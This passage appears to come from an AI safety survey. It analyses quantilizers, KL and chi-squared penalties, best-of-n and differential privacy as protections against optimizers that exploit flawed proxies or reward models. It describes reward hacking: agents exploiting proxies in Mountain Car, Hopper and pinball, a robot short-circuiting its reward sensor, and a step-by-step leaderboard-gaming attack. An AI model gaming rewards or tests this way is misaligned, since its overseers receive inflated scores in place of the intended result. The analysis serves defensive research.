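First, for any rule, all of the hidden cost might fall on the option a with the largest density ratio, t. If the cost is k/D(a) there and zero everywhere else, it averages k under the base distribution but t × k under the rule. So the worst case depends only on the largest density ratio. If the rule ever picks an option that the base distribution never produces, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

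Second, among rules that keep every ratio at or below t, the one with the highest average score gives the top-scoring options t times their base probability until the total reaches 1. This happens after the top 1/t of the base distribution, so the rule is a quantilizer with q = 1/t.

The guaranteed true value is the quantilizer's average proxy score minus k/q. A smaller q raises both the average score and k/q, so the best q is the one that maximizes the difference. If the scores barely differ, the best choice is q = 1, which imitates the base distribution. Khalaf and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for soft best-of-n, finding that it is best to ignore the proxy if it always conflicts with the true reward.

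In the grid example with the rare flaw, where a flawed plan loses 100 units, the quantilizer's average true value peaks at about 1.27 when q is around 1/28, compared with a peak of 1.14 for best-of-n. But the quantilizer isn't always safer. With q = 1/10, it makes every plan in the top tenth ten times as likely, while best-of-10 comes close to that factor only for the highest scorers. If the flawed plans were spread evenly through the top tenth, the quantilizer would raise the risk of choosing one tenfold, and best-of-10 only about 6.5-fold.

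The same reasoning applies to ordinary inaccuracy. If the proxy's average absolute error under the base distribution is k, the quantilizer's average true value is at most k/q below its average proxy score. This bound is useful because developers can estimate k from a sample, although a sample can miss a rare error large enough to change the average.

### Why a likelihood bonus is not enough

A designer might hope for similar protection from a rule that picks the option with the highest value of

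score + λ × ln D(a),

where λ sets how much the rule favours typical options. Carey points out that rules of this kind can do unlimited harm, because they settle on a single option. An option chosen with certainty has a density ratio of 1/D(a), which is enormous when the source can produce many different plans.

Suppose the grid source produces a million plans with equal probability. The likelihood term is then the same for all of them, so the rule picks the highest-scoring plan whatever λ is. If that plan is flawed, it runs every time. With continuous options, such as exact power settings, each option has probability zero under the base distribution, and the density ratio has no upper bound.

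A KL penalty on a whole policy differs because it also includes the logarithm of the policy's own probabilities, which favours spreading probability over many options.

### When hidden effects can also be good

So far the proxy has left out only costs. Carey considers hidden effects that can be good or bad, where the true value is the proxy score plus the hidden effect. The trusted source shows only that this effect averages at least −k. Which rule has the best guarantee depends on how extreme the hidden effects can be.

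| Possible hidden effects | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Arbitrarily bad, but no better than c | A quantilizer, for some q |
| Arbitrarily good, but no worse than −c | Pure optimization or pure imitation |
| Arbitrarily good or bad | Pure imitation |

In the first case, the true value can fall short of the proxy score by

k/q + c × (1 − q)/q.

The second term grows quickly. With k = 0.01 and q = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 0.1 if there are no hidden benefits (c = 0), but it can reach 9.1 if hidden benefits can be as large as one unit (c = 1).

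For example, suppose nine in ten of the engineers' plans keep spare capacity for storms, which is worth one unit that the simulator doesn't count. The other tenth, which are the cheapest, have none and lose an average of 9.1 units each. The hidden effects average −0.01 across all the plans, so the source looks almost harmless. But a planner that picks from the cheapest tenth always gets a plan with no spare capacity.

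In the second case, pure optimization guarantees the highest possible score minus c, and pure imitation guarantees the average score minus k. A quantilizer might suffer the full loss c on every option it picks, because a huge benefit among the options it ignores could keep the base average up. It would take this loss without earning the highest score. (Carey's theorem, as printed, puts every rule below both guarantees. The proof supports only the weaker claim that no rule beats the better of the two.)

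When harms and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, any departure from imitation is risky. It makes some option more likely and another less likely. If the first is vastly harmful and the second vastly beneficial, the two could offset each other in the base average but no longer do so once their probabilities change.

Operators can avoid this problem if they measure harms separately instead of letting benefits cancel them. In the storm example, harm alone averages 0.91 per plan, and multiplying by ten gives 9.1, an accurate warning. But this only helps if the average harm is small. According to MIRI, the institute where Taylor worked, her paper found that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. If everyday decisions have large and unpredictable long-run consequences, even human behaviour has a high average harm, and a limit of ten times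 that amount guarantees little.

### Carey's experiments with games and a simulated robot

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks, each with a proxy that a reinforcement learning agent could exploit.

- **Mountain Car.** A car in a valley has to reach a finish line on the right-hand hill as fast as possible. The proxy is how far right the car is at each moment, and the agent trained on it stayed on the hill without finishing.
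- **Hopper.** A simulated one-legged robot has to stay up and move forward. The proxy is how far it leans forward at the ankle, which went with good performance in the human demonstrations. The trained agent leaned forward and fell over.
- **Video Pinball.** The proxy is the game score, and the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it scores points indefinitely. The trained agent trapped the ball.

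For each task, Carey collected recordings of people playing, ranked them by proxy score, and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction q. The baseline was a network trained to imitate all the recordings.

In all three tasks, the quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than the agents trained on the proxy, but only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation. Larger values of q brought little improvement over imitation on Hopper, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on Mountain Car and Video Pinball. The abstract's statement that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too broad.

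The results also don't follow the theory closely. Video Pinball is the only one of the three where a quantilizer has a guarantee under Carey's conditions, because its hidden effect can never be positive. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the theorem applies to exact sampling from the top fraction, which a network trained on a few recordings only approximates. The top 1% of recordings is about 38 episodes for Hopper but only about four for Video Pinball. The network can also take actions that no player took, which the theorem doesn't cover.

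Carey notes that researchers working on planning with learned world models had independently arrived at the same method. They ranked behaviour by the performance their model predicted, but did not analyse in much detail why this worked.

### Randomizing over corrupted rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents whose observed reward is false in some states. In one example, a cleaning robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

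Their quantilizing agent explores every state, then picks one uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. It has no trusted base distribution, and its safety depends instead on the assumption that false rewards are rare and high true rewards are common.

More exactly, let rewards run from 0 to 1 and let f be the largest share of states that can have false rewards. Assume that at most a share δ of states have a true reward below δ, whatever δ is. Then at least a share 1 − δ of the states should pass the threshold, and the chance of picking a false one is at most f/(1 − δ). The average true reward is therefore at least

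δ × (1 − f/(1 − δ)).

This guarantee is largest at δ = 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². If at most 0.1% of states have false rewards, the agent gets a true reward of at least about 0.94 out of 1. Under the same conditions, an agent that seeks the highest observed reward can get almost no true reward.

Other kinds of randomness don't give the same protection. A softmax agent, which chooses actions with probabilities that rise with their estimated value, can fail when many actions lead to the same state with a falsely high reward. Each of those actions has a high estimated value, so together they take up most of the probability. A quantilizer that picks among states counts that state only once, however many actions lead to it.

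Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid of tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, the goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times, with a million steps per run. The table shows each agent's average true reward. For the quantilizing agent, it shows the lowest and highest results from three thresholds.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning (seeks the highest reward) | Softmax | Quantilizing agent |
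|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05–0.38 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.50–0.62 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.67–0.77 |

With two or four goals, these averages are close to what an even choice among the high-reward tiles would give (0.60 and 0.72). Individual runs vary widely, because a run that picks the false tile stays there. With one goal, all three thresholds admit the same two tiles, so an even choice should give 0.45 each time. The shortfall is too large to be chance and probably comes from how the experiment implemented the agent.

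Outside such simple worlds, an agent usually can't stay in one good state, so it has to choose among policies rather than states. Everitt and colleagues' general version picks at random among high-scoring policies that earn reward in separate sets of states, because otherwise the policies might all get their reward from the same false state. They describe this version as unsuitable for practical use, and its guarantee becomes weak when an agent spends most of its time travelling between rewards.

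### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with fewer bits?

One criticism is that quantilizers are essentially an older safety proposal, the low-bandwidth oracle, which is a system that can affect the world only by sending a short answer, perhaps a few bits. A quantilizer performs about as well as a maximizer that can specify its choice with only log₂(1/q) bits, which is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 6.6 bits for q = 0.01.

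To see why, imagine a long list of strategies drawn at random from the base distribution. A strategy from the top fraction q usually appears within the first few multiples of 1/q entries, so a maximizer can identify one by its position in the list using about log₂(1/q) bits. Conversely, suppose the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, so that a strategy that takes n bits to describe has probability 2^(−n), up to a constant factor. A quantilizer with q of that size then does at least as well as that strategy. On this view, doubts about whether limiting a powerful system to short answers makes it safe also apply to quantilizers.

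The equivalence holds for performance, but it leaves out where the strategies come from. If the few bits select from a list of ten plans that the trusted source produced independently, the risk is at most ten times the base risk, even if the system choosing among them is trying to cause harm. If the same bits specify a short computer program, there is no such limit, because nobody has reason to trust short programs in general. The criticism therefore applies to quantilizers with an untrusted base distribution. It also shows that the protection weakens quickly as the answer gets longer, since 14 bits are enough to choose among more than 10,000 plans, and a list that long probably includes a flawed one.

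### When the top fraction is mostly bad

A quantilizer does badly if most of the options it keeps are harmful. In the grid example, this happens when q is one in 10,000, the same as the share of flawed plans, because the top fraction then consists entirely of flawed plans. The theorem still holds, but it allows a risk of 100%. If q is too large, the quantilizer keeps too many mediocre plans and does little better than the base distribution. If every high-scoring option is harmful, the proxy is bad and no value of q gives a good result.

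Choosing at random from options within a few percent of the highest score avoids mediocre plans but is more dangerous, because if the flawed plans score far above all sound ones, only flawed plans fall in that range. This rule also sets no fixed limit on the density ratio.

Discarding the top of the ranking can work better when operators expect the worst errors there. If the grid planner drops the top 0.1% of plans and picks from the rest of the top tenth, it removes every flawed plan and lowers the average true value only from 1.24 to 1.23. This benefit depends on knowing where the flawed plans rank. If operators don't know how much harm each plan would do, the guarantee is slightly weaker because the planner chooses from fewer plans.

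Another remedy is to set a goal that many safe plans can fully achieve. The operators could give the same maximum score to every plan that meets demand below a target cost. If a fifth of the source's plans do this, picking at random among them raises the risk at most fivefold. Lowering the target cost would shrink the share of successful plans and weaken the guarantee.

### What caution costs

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, argues that limiting optimization restricts planning in general and that the safety benefits of quantilizers probably won't justify their drawbacks.

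How much performance quantilizers give up depends on how rare good solutions are. With bell-curve scores and errors, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 achieves an average true value of 1.88, about 70% of what best-of-10,000 achieves when there is no flaw. That loss might be acceptable for a power grid. But the limit on density ratios applies to successes as well as disasters. If experts' attempts at a problem succeed one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that imitates them succeeds at most one time in 10,000. Lost performance is therefore a much stronger objection to using quantilizers for research problems that people rarely solve than for routine tasks they already do fairly well.

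### Finding a suitable base distribution

Taylor et al. consider the choice of base distribution the main problem with quantilizers. A random draw from it has to be safe, and a random draw from its top 1% has to be likely to solve the task. A uniform distribution over everything a system could do is easy to define but usually not safe to draw from. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with a uniform base distribution among the decision rules it analyses for power-seeking.

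Human behaviour is the usual suggestion for the base distribution, since people rarely cause disasters in routine work. But a very accurate model of one engineer might predict a single plan with near certainty, which would leave the quantilizer little to choose from. A less accurate model would offer more variety, but some of it would come from the model's mistakes.

One possible answer is to vary the circumstances slightly and collect the plans the engineer would produce in each case. For example, the list of options could appear in a different order, or the engineer could have just read some unrelated words. Many reasonable plans go unchosen only because nobody thought of them, and small changes like these might lead the engineer to propose them. The changes could also produce worse plans, so operators would still have to measure how often plans from the varied source do harm. If the source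 is a trained model, operators would also have to ask whether its training has already optimized the plans it proposes, a problem discussed in a later section.

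## What do penalties for leaving the trusted distribution guarantee?

A quantilizer caps the density ratio of every option. Developers who train language models usually control an average instead, by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Whether it protects against the reward model's errors depends mostly on how large those errors can get.

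### The penalized objective and its solution

Let D(a) be the base probability of option a and s(a) its score. The designer looks for the policy π that maximizes

average score − (1/β) × KL(π, D).

The solution is the exponential reweighting that Mroueh gives, described earlier:

π_β(a) = D(a) × exp(β·s(a)) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(β·s) under the base distribution. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective. For any policy π, the objective then equals

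(1/β) × [ln Z − KL(π, π_β)].

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so π_β is the best choice. The adjustable parameter is the temperature, 1/β, which is also the weight of the penalty.

In the grid example with bell-curve scores and errors, this reweighting raises the average true value by β, with a KL divergence of β² nats. At 2 nats, the gain is 1.41, compared with 1.14 for a quantilizer with the same divergence.

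The comparison reverses when the source contains the rare flaw. Best-of-n and quantilizers use only the ranking of the plans, but exponential reweighting also depends on how much higher the flawed plans score. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is flawed and β = 1.41. Flawed plans then run 6% of the time if the simulator scores them 6, and 95% of the time if it scores them 10. The divergence also changes under a fixed penalty, rising from 2 nats to about 8.6 when flawed plans score 10. If flawed plans score 6 and lose 100 units, the best β gives an average true value of 0.35, while the best quantilizer gives 1.27.

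### How far a KL budget can move an average

The rearranged objective also gives a general bound. Because KL(π, π_β) cannot be negative, every policy within K nats of the base distribution satisfies

average of X under π ≤ K/t + (1/t) × ln(average of exp(t·X) under D)

for any quantity X and any positive t. Suppose X has normal-like tails of width σ, meaning that the logarithm of the average of exp(t·(X − mean)) is at most t²σ²/2. The same choice of t as in the earlier bound on reward gains then limits the rise in the mean of X to σ√(2K).

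Aouad and colleagues trace this square-root law to Russo and Zou's work on selection bias in data analysis. There the optimizer is an analyst who decides which result to report after looking at the data. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) shows that limiting the information the analyst uses limits the resulting bias, even if nobody knows how the analyst chooses. Mroueh applied the law to language models and noted that no training algorithm can beat it. For somewhat heavier tails, the bound gains an extra term proportional to K.

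The most useful choice of X is the model's error. If the simulator's errors have a width of 1, a policy within 2 nats can raise the average error by at most 2 units. A policy with an average score of 2.83 therefore has an average true value of at least 0.83, even if the errors depend on the plans in an unknown way. With independent errors, the figure is 1.41.

The formula is almost useless for rare harms. A harm that either happens or doesn't has a width of at most ½, so the formula allows 2 nats to shift its probability by as much as 100 percentage points. An exact calculation gives a tighter bound.

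### What each measure permits

A quantilizer with q = e^(−2) picks from roughly the top 13.5% of plans. Every plan it can choose has a density ratio of e², or 7.39, so the quantilizer's KL divergence is 2 nats and its chi-squared divergence is 7.39 − 1 = 6.39.

Suppose the operators know that a share p = 1/10,000 of the trusted source's plans is harmful, but they don't know h, the chance that the optimized policy runs a harmful plan.

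If they know the largest density ratio, then h is at most 7.39 × p, or 0.074%.

A chi-squared divergence of 6.39 limits how far the probability of a harmful plan can rise from its base value, p, to its new value, h. The difference h − p equals the base average of (density ratio − 1) × (harm − p), where harm is 1 for harmful plans and 0 for the rest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the product of the two factors' standard deviations, which is √6.39 × √(p(1 − p)), or about 0.025. So h could reach about 2.5%.

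If they know the KL divergence, they can sort the plans into harmful and sound. Merging options into groups never increases a KL divergence, so

h·ln(h/p) + (1 − h)·ln((1 − h)/(1 − p)) ≤ 2.

At h = 0.28, the first term is 2.22 and the second is −0.24. Their sum is just under the budget, so the limit is about 28%.

| Known about the policy | Most harm, base rate 1 in 10,000 | Most harm, base rate 1 in a million | Density ratio of harmful plans at the limit (first case) |
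|---|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio 7.39 | 0.074% | 0.00074% | 7.39 |
| Chi-squared divergence 6.39 | 2.5% | 0.25% | about 250 |
| KL divergence 2 nats | 28% | 18% | about 2,800 |

The quantilizer never exceeds the first row. The other rows describe different policies with the same divergence.

When harms vary in size, each measure also requires different knowledge about them. With a cap on the density ratio, the bound is the cap times the average harm, so operators need to know only that average. The chi-squared bound requires the average squared harm, and the KL bound requires the average of an exponential of the harm, which can be infinite.

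### Why a KL penalty fails under heavy-tailed errors

That average is infinite for heavy-tailed errors, which makes Z infinite for every β above zero. The penalized objective then has no maximum, however large the penalty. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the base distribution's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

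The construction picks a very high threshold t and raises the probability of scoring above it to c/t, for a fixed c. Those scores all exceed t, so the average score rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/P(score > t)). When the score distribution has heavy tails, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

The table applies this to errors that follow the same Student's t-distribution as the earlier heavy-tailed example. Each row's policy has an average error of 10.

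| Bar t | How often the policy's error exceeds the bar | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7% | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.67% | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.067% | 0.013 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00067% | 0.0002 |

At 0.013 nats, a normal error with the same variance could rise by at most 0.28.

The true value barely changes under these policies if it has normal-like tails, because the σ√(2K) bound still applies to it. At 0.013 nats, its average stays within 0.16 standard deviations of the base average. Developers would get a huge score and a tiny divergence but no real improvement, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The same bound prevents a large loss, unless the possible losses are heavy-tailed too.

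Training may not find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence will more likely grow together under an ordinary penalty, possibly along with true value. They are more pessimistic about training that adjusts the penalty to hold KL at a target. In their informal argument, a policy can vary the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme the exploits are. Once exploits supply most of the reward, the policy loses less reward by lowering quality than by exploiting less often.

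Bounding the reward prevents the problem, but it can create a new error when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. A trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

A lighter penalty raises the average true value without limit under the same conditions as stronger selection did earlier, including independent errors with very thin tails. The factor exp(β × score) then splits into one factor for the true value and one for the error, so the policy reweights true value exactly as if there were no error. (Kwa and colleagues' theorem, as printed, also covers errors with exponential tails, but for those a light enough penalty again leaves no maximum.)

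Current reward models may not have tails heavy enough for the construction. Kwa and colleagues ran an adversarial search for strings that an open reward model overrates. The language model was so unlikely to write the best one that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, though, and the scores might have heavier tails elsewhere.

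### Chi-squared penalties

Penalizing the chi-squared divergence requires only that errors have a finite variance. Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a guarantee for proxies that correlate with the true reward under the base policy. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their base averages, and let r be the correlation. The proxy then equals

r × true reward + √(1 − r²) × e,

where e has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz step used above, no policy can raise the average of e above √χ², where χ² is its chi-squared divergence. Rearranging gives

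gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, for example, the true reward has certainly risen if the proxy has gained more than 0.6 standard deviations. Developers can check this without measuring the true reward again, and they can also use the formula to set the penalty's weight. However, there may be no policy with a positive bound.

They do need to know r, and rare flaws make it hard to estimate. In the grid example, the correlation is 0.71 without the flaw. Adding flawed plans that score 6 and lose 100 units lowers it to 0.47, but a sample of 1,000 plans would probably contain none of them, so the estimate would still be about 0.71.

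Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five settings, including the traffic simulator described earlier. Some penalties compared the actions two policies would take in the same situation, which is the usual approach, and others compared the policies' occupancy measures, which also reflect the situations they reach. If a controller gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time than the base policy would, for example, its actions stay close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement.

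The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.7 | −11.2 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
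| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions | 16.94 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse. In glucose control, switching the penalty from actions to occupancy mattered more than switching from KL to chi-squared. The gap between the two divergences was large only in the tomato grid. When the penalty compared only the situations reached, KL did slightly better than chi-squared on the pandemic task. For the language model, the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty. These results therefore give moderate support for chi-squared over KL. The more practical advantage of chi-squared may be that it worked over a wider range of penalty weights.

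*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* helps to explain that tolerance. Let w be the penalty weight, applied to half the chi-squared divergence. The best policy then gives each option a density ratio of

max(0, (score − c)/w),

where c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio grows in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially. For scores between 0 and 1, it is at most 1 + 1/w, while a KL penalty of the same weight allows up to e^(1/w). At w = 0.1 these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

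The paper illustrates the difference with four options. A safe option has a base probability of ½ and a true reward of 0.5, which the reward model predicts correctly. Two rare options have true rewards of 1 and 0, but the training data includes neither, and the reward model swaps their rewards. The last option is common and has a true reward of 0. If each rare option has a base probability of 1 in 20,000, the average true reward is as follows.

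| Penalty weight w | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The two weights are not on a common scale, so the rows don't represent equal caution. The KL penalty works only in a narrow range of weights. Too much weight leaves a lot of probability on the worthless option, and too little puts nearly all of it on the overrated one. The paper's discussion suggests that no KL weight works well in this example, but a weight of 0.1 does. In a more elaborate construction in the paper's appendix, every KL weight fails.

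The paper also makes a one-line change to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The original formula uses the logarithm of the density ratio, and the new one adds the ratio itself. Given enough data, the resulting policy provably does nearly as well as any policy that the reference model covers well, assuming the trained model can represent the best penalized policy.

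### When best-of-n falls short

The same mathematics shows a weakness in best-of-n. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that when the reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε under the base distribution, no method can guarantee a shortfall from a good target policy smaller than √C × ε, up to a constant. Here C is the target's average density ratio.

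For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues' bound on the shortfall has two parts. The first, roughly C/n, arises because a small search may miss the good answers. The second, √n × ε, comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, since best-of-n has an average density ratio of about n/2. The best choice of n leaves a shortfall of order ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues constructed problems where best-of-n can do no better. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if ε is 0.001 and C is close to 1, the best n is about 100 and the shortfall is about 0.01, ten times the theoretical minimum.

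If the target's largest density ratio is also small, best-of-n comes close to the minimum. Otherwise it does worse, because a larger n yields better answers but loosens the only limit on exploitation.

Their alternative draws N candidates and uses the scores to estimate the constant c in the chi-squared formula. It then draws new candidates one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to (score − c)/w, or zero if the score is below c. A larger N makes the sampling more accurate, while w alone limits the density ratio. Soft best-of-n also has separate settings for accuracy and the density ratio, but its exponential weights allow much larger ratios. With the right w, the new method matches the theoretical minimum up to a constant, and drawing more candidates cannot raise its shortfall above the proven bound. Choosing that w requires estimates of ε and C.

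On GSM8K, with one reward model and several base models, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while the new method's did not decline. These guarantees concern average error and can be very loose for rare flaws. If one plan in 10,000 has an error of 1 and the rest have none, ε is 0.01 and the √n × ε term is about 3% at n = 10. But the actual harm is at most 0.1%, because the density ratio is capped.

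### Penalties as robustness to an adversary

Maximizing the KL-penalized score is also the same as maximizing the worst-case score over a particular set of errors in the reward. Suppose that after the designer picks a policy, an adversary may subtract a correction Δ(a) from each score, as long as the base average of exp(β·Δ) is at most 1. By the general KL bound, the adversary can lower the policy's average score by at most KL/β. The correction Δ = (1/β) × ln(density ratio) reaches this limit, so the worst-case score equals the KL-penalized score. Eysenbach and Levine, and later Brekelmans and colleagues, developed this view of regularization. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied choices, is the special case with a uniform base distribution.

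The set of corrections is small. Their average under the base distribution cannot be above zero, so the adversary has to raise some scores to lower others. A uniform correction on options with total base probability p cannot exceed ln(1/p)/β. For the one-in-10,000 flaw, that limit is 9.2/β, or 6.5 units at β = 1.41. A flawed plan that scores 6 and is worth −100 is overrated by 106 units. The set could include a correction that large only if β were below 0.087, and the penalty would then allow a gain in true value of less than 0.09. The set excludes heavy-tailed corrections at every β.

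A penalty of λ × √χ² corresponds to a simpler set: all corrections with a base average of zero and a standard deviation of at most λ. The flaw and the ordinary bell-curve errors together have a standard deviation of about 1.46, slightly more than the scores' 1.42, so a designer who prepared for every error of this size would never leave the base distribution. The known correlation rules out part of the set, so Laidlaw and colleagues' formula gives a smaller penalty of 1.25, which still allows some optimization. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on their correlation-based definition.

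## Can noise protect a trusted model that is queried many times?

Caps and penalties restrict which options an optimizer can choose. Adding noise to the scores it receives instead restricts what it can learn about the model's mistakes. The theory comes from data privacy, where noise stops people from working out individual records from published statistics. The theory gives strong guarantees against errors that come from limited data, but the grid simulator's omission of cascading failures is a different kind of error.

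### How scores give away a test

Suppose the grid operators want a program that predicts whether a certain line will overload each day. They test predictions on 4,000 recorded days and report only the percentage that were right. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how someone who knows nothing about power grids could still get a high score:

1. Submit k lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
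3. For each day, predict whatever most of the kept lists predicted.

A kept list is right, by luck, on about 50.6% of these 4,000 days. The majority vote combines many of these small advantages.

| Lists submitted | Score of the best single list | Score of the majority vote | Accuracy on new days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 52.3% | 57% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71% | 50% |

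Picking the best single list is best-of-n, and its overestimate grows only as √(ln k). The majority vote's overestimate grows roughly as √(k/n), where n here is the number of test days, because the final list depends on the earlier scores, which makes it an adaptive query.

Rounding the scores helps against the attack only if it is at least as coarse as 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points here. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, rounded to 0.001 percentage points at the time. A search not intended as an attack can have the same effect if it builds new candidates from those that scored well before.

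### Differential privacy

A randomized procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record and any set of outputs O,

P(output in O, given S) ≤ e^ε × P(output in O, given S′).

Differential privacy caps the density ratio between a procedure's outputs on two datasets that differ in one record, rather than between an optimized choice and a base distribution. At ε = 0.1, replacing one record makes any output at most 1.11 times as likely.

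Averages are easy to make private. If each record contributes a score between 0 and 1, replacing one record moves the average by at most 1/n, so adding noise from a Laplace distribution (a two-sided exponential) with scale 1/(nε) is enough. With 4,000 days and ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.35 percentage points, less than the 0.8 points of sampling error already in the test.

The guarantee still holds when the analyst chooses each query based on earlier answers. Once those answers are fixed, so is the analyst's way of choosing the next query, and replacing one record changes the probability of the next answer by a factor of at most e^ε. Over k queries these factors multiply to at most e^(kε), so the values of ε add up. Further computation on the answers doesn't increase this total, because it doesn't touch the data.

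Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, shows that simple addition is the best possible rule for this strict definition. But in his example, the total reaches its maximum only if the noise has the same sign in every answer, which has a probability of 2^(−k). Allowing a small extra probability δ on the right-hand side of the definition gives a much better total. *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) states this "advanced composition" theorem, which for k queries gives

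total ε = √(2k·ln(1/δ))·ε + k·ε·(e^ε − 1).

For 100 queries at ε = 0.1 each, simple addition gives a total ε of 10, while the advanced composition theorem gives about 6.3 with δ at one in a million. A tighter formula in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) gives 5.8. The advantage over simple addition grows with the number of queries. For 10,000 queries at ε = 0.01 each, simple addition gives 100, but the advanced composition theorem still gives about 6.3.

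### Why privacy prevents overfitting

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses privacy to guarantee accuracy. If an analyst fixes a question before anyone collects the data, the average over n records differs from the true average by more than τ with probability at most 2e^(−2τ²n). But an analyst who has already seen answers from the data might choose a question for which these records are misleading.

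Two datasets of size n differ in at most n records, so under differential privacy, replacing the whole dataset changes the probability that any given question is asked by a factor of at most e^(εn), where ε is the total over all queries. A misleading match between question and data is therefore at most e^(εn) times as likely as with fresh data. If the total ε is τ², the probability of a misleading match is still at most 2e^(−τ²n).

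The quantilizer's guarantee has the same form, a small base risk multiplied by a capped ratio. Limiting only an average would again be too weak. Dwork and colleagues note that if the answers carry k bits of mutual information about the data, an event with probability δ on fresh data can still have a probability of about k/(2·log₂(1/δ)). As δ shrinks, this probability falls as slowly as the harm allowed by a KL budget.

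When the records are independent, a refined version of the argument allows a total ε of about τ. If ε simply adds up, each of k queries gets τ/k, and the noise in each answer has scale k/(nτ). Keeping the noise constant then limits k to growing in proportion to n, which is no better than using fresh records for every query. With advanced composition, the noise grows as √k, so k can grow as n². *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) summarizes this by saying that the number of uses grows roughly with the square of the test set's size.

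### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues' main algorithm, Thresholdout, spends this allowance more carefully. The analyst has free access to the training data but can reach the test data, or holdout set, only through the algorithm. Each query is a function that gives every record a score between 0 and 1. The operators choose a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B, and the algorithm works as follows:

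1. Before the first query, add Laplace noise of scale 2σ to the threshold.
2. For each query, refuse to answer if the budget has run out.
3. Otherwise, compute the average score on the training set and on the holdout set. Add fresh noise of scale 4σ to the noisy threshold.
4. If the two averages differ by no more than the result, return the training average.
5. If they differ by more, return the holdout average plus noise of scale σ, subtract one from the budget, and draw new noise for the threshold.

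(The paper's introduction describes the output in step 5 as a noisy training average, but the pseudocode uses the holdout average.)

Step 4 reveals only that the two averages are close, since the analyst could have computed the training average alone. The noise in the comparison stops the analyst from finding the exact difference by asking many similar questions. Answers from step 4 leak so little private information that the total privacy loss depends mainly on how often the algorithm reaches step 5. This method is called the sparse vector technique. Dwork and Roth's *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* is the standard textbook on such methods.

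To keep every answer within τ of the truth with probability 1 − β, the holdout set needs a size of order

(ln(m/β)/τ²) × √(B·ln(ln(m/β)/τ)),

where m is the total number of queries. Because m appears only inside logarithms, the analyst can ask exponentially many questions. The number that overfit the training data can grow only roughly as n².

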